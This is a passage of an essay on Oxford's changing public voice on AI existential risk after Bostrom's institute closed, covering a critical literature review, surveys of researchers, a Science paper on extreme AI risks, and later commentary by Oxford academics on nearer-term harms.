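Bareis and colleagues are much more critical of existential risk research. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals and found 233 entries. They removed duplicates and papers that were not mainly about the subject, then closely read the remaining 81. They found bold claims with little support, and definitions of AI that relied on human qualities. One author predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality". Few of the papers considered who would own the machines, what infrastructure they would need or how society might respond. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable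 outcome and more on the conditions it would require.

This is a reasonable request, and it applies to Bostrom's work as well as to weaker papers. But the review covers only articles in indexed journals, which its authors chose because they expected higher standards there. This leaves out *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and much of the technical research, which appears at conferences or online. A critic who wants to refute the case for existential risk has to address its best versions, wherever they appeared.

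The review also calls Bostrom and Ord "controversial academics" and groups them with Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen as products of the longtermist movement. The grouping is odd, since the review also describes Andreessen as an accelerationist, someone who wants technology to advance faster. The description of Bostrom and Ord is fair enough, but it doesn't show that their standing has fallen. Both had plenty of critics before April 2024, and Bareis and colleagues searched for papers only five months after the closure, too soon for most published work to reflect it.

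Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk was not among the top ten concerns in an analysis of thousands of written survey answers from AI researchers. This is consistent with the earlier survey in which many researchers thought an AI catastrophe plausible, since people can think a disaster possible and still name a more immediate problem when asked what worries them. Neither survey covered researchers' opinions of philosophers.

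### Who speaks for Oxford now

Oxford continued to publicise warnings about extinction after the institute closed. On 20 May 2024, 34 days after the closure, the University of Oxford (2024) announced a paper in *Science*, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". The announcement mentioned "a very real chance" that unchecked AI could lead to a catastrophe that included human extinction. Two of the paper's authors, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, had Oxford affiliations. Brauner, from the computer science department, told the university's press office that nuclear weapons and the internet had gone from science fiction to reality within years, and that AI was no different.

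The press office used Hinton's reputation as well as Oxford's. Its notes for editors described Hinton, another co-author, as the world's most-cited computer scientist. It had used Musk's fame in much the same way in 2015. Oxford was evidently not embarrassed by the idea that AI might kill everyone, whatever its reasons for closing the institute.

Toby Ord is now at the Oxford Martin School, so journalists can still find an Oxford philosopher who worries about extinction. However, much of the recent press coverage of Oxford's experts has been about other dangers. In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI, warned that companies were releasing products before they understood the flaws. Sample (2026), in *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, reported his fear of an accident that would destroy confidence in AI, as the 1937 *Hindenburg* fire, which killed 36 people,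 destroyed confidence in airships. Such an accident would be far less severe than human extinction.

RNZ took up Wooldridge's concern in New Zealand three weeks later, in the radio item *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026). The headline would have suited an interview with Bostrom equally well. People had to hear the item or read its description to learn that the professor was a computer scientist and the disaster was commercial.

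Other parts of the university concentrate on harms that have already begun. In the first four months of 2026, the AI Ethics at Oxford blog published posts on sexual abuse involving chatbots, theology, and companies that use ethics for show. The Oxford Internet Institute's press page *How public opinion is turning against AI* lists its researchers' comments from July 2026 on medical advice, entry-level jobs and political bias in chatbots. Many of these researchers had worked on such questions while Bostrom's institute was still open, so they were not replacing it. But without it, they make up a larger share of what the public hears from Oxford about AI.

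In October 2026, Oxford Internet Institute professors Mittelstadt and Wachter responded to that autumn's alarm with *AI's existential crisis* (2026), published on the university's website. They argued that the public funds and fuels AI, and that when companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, people should demand more in return than promises of economic growth.
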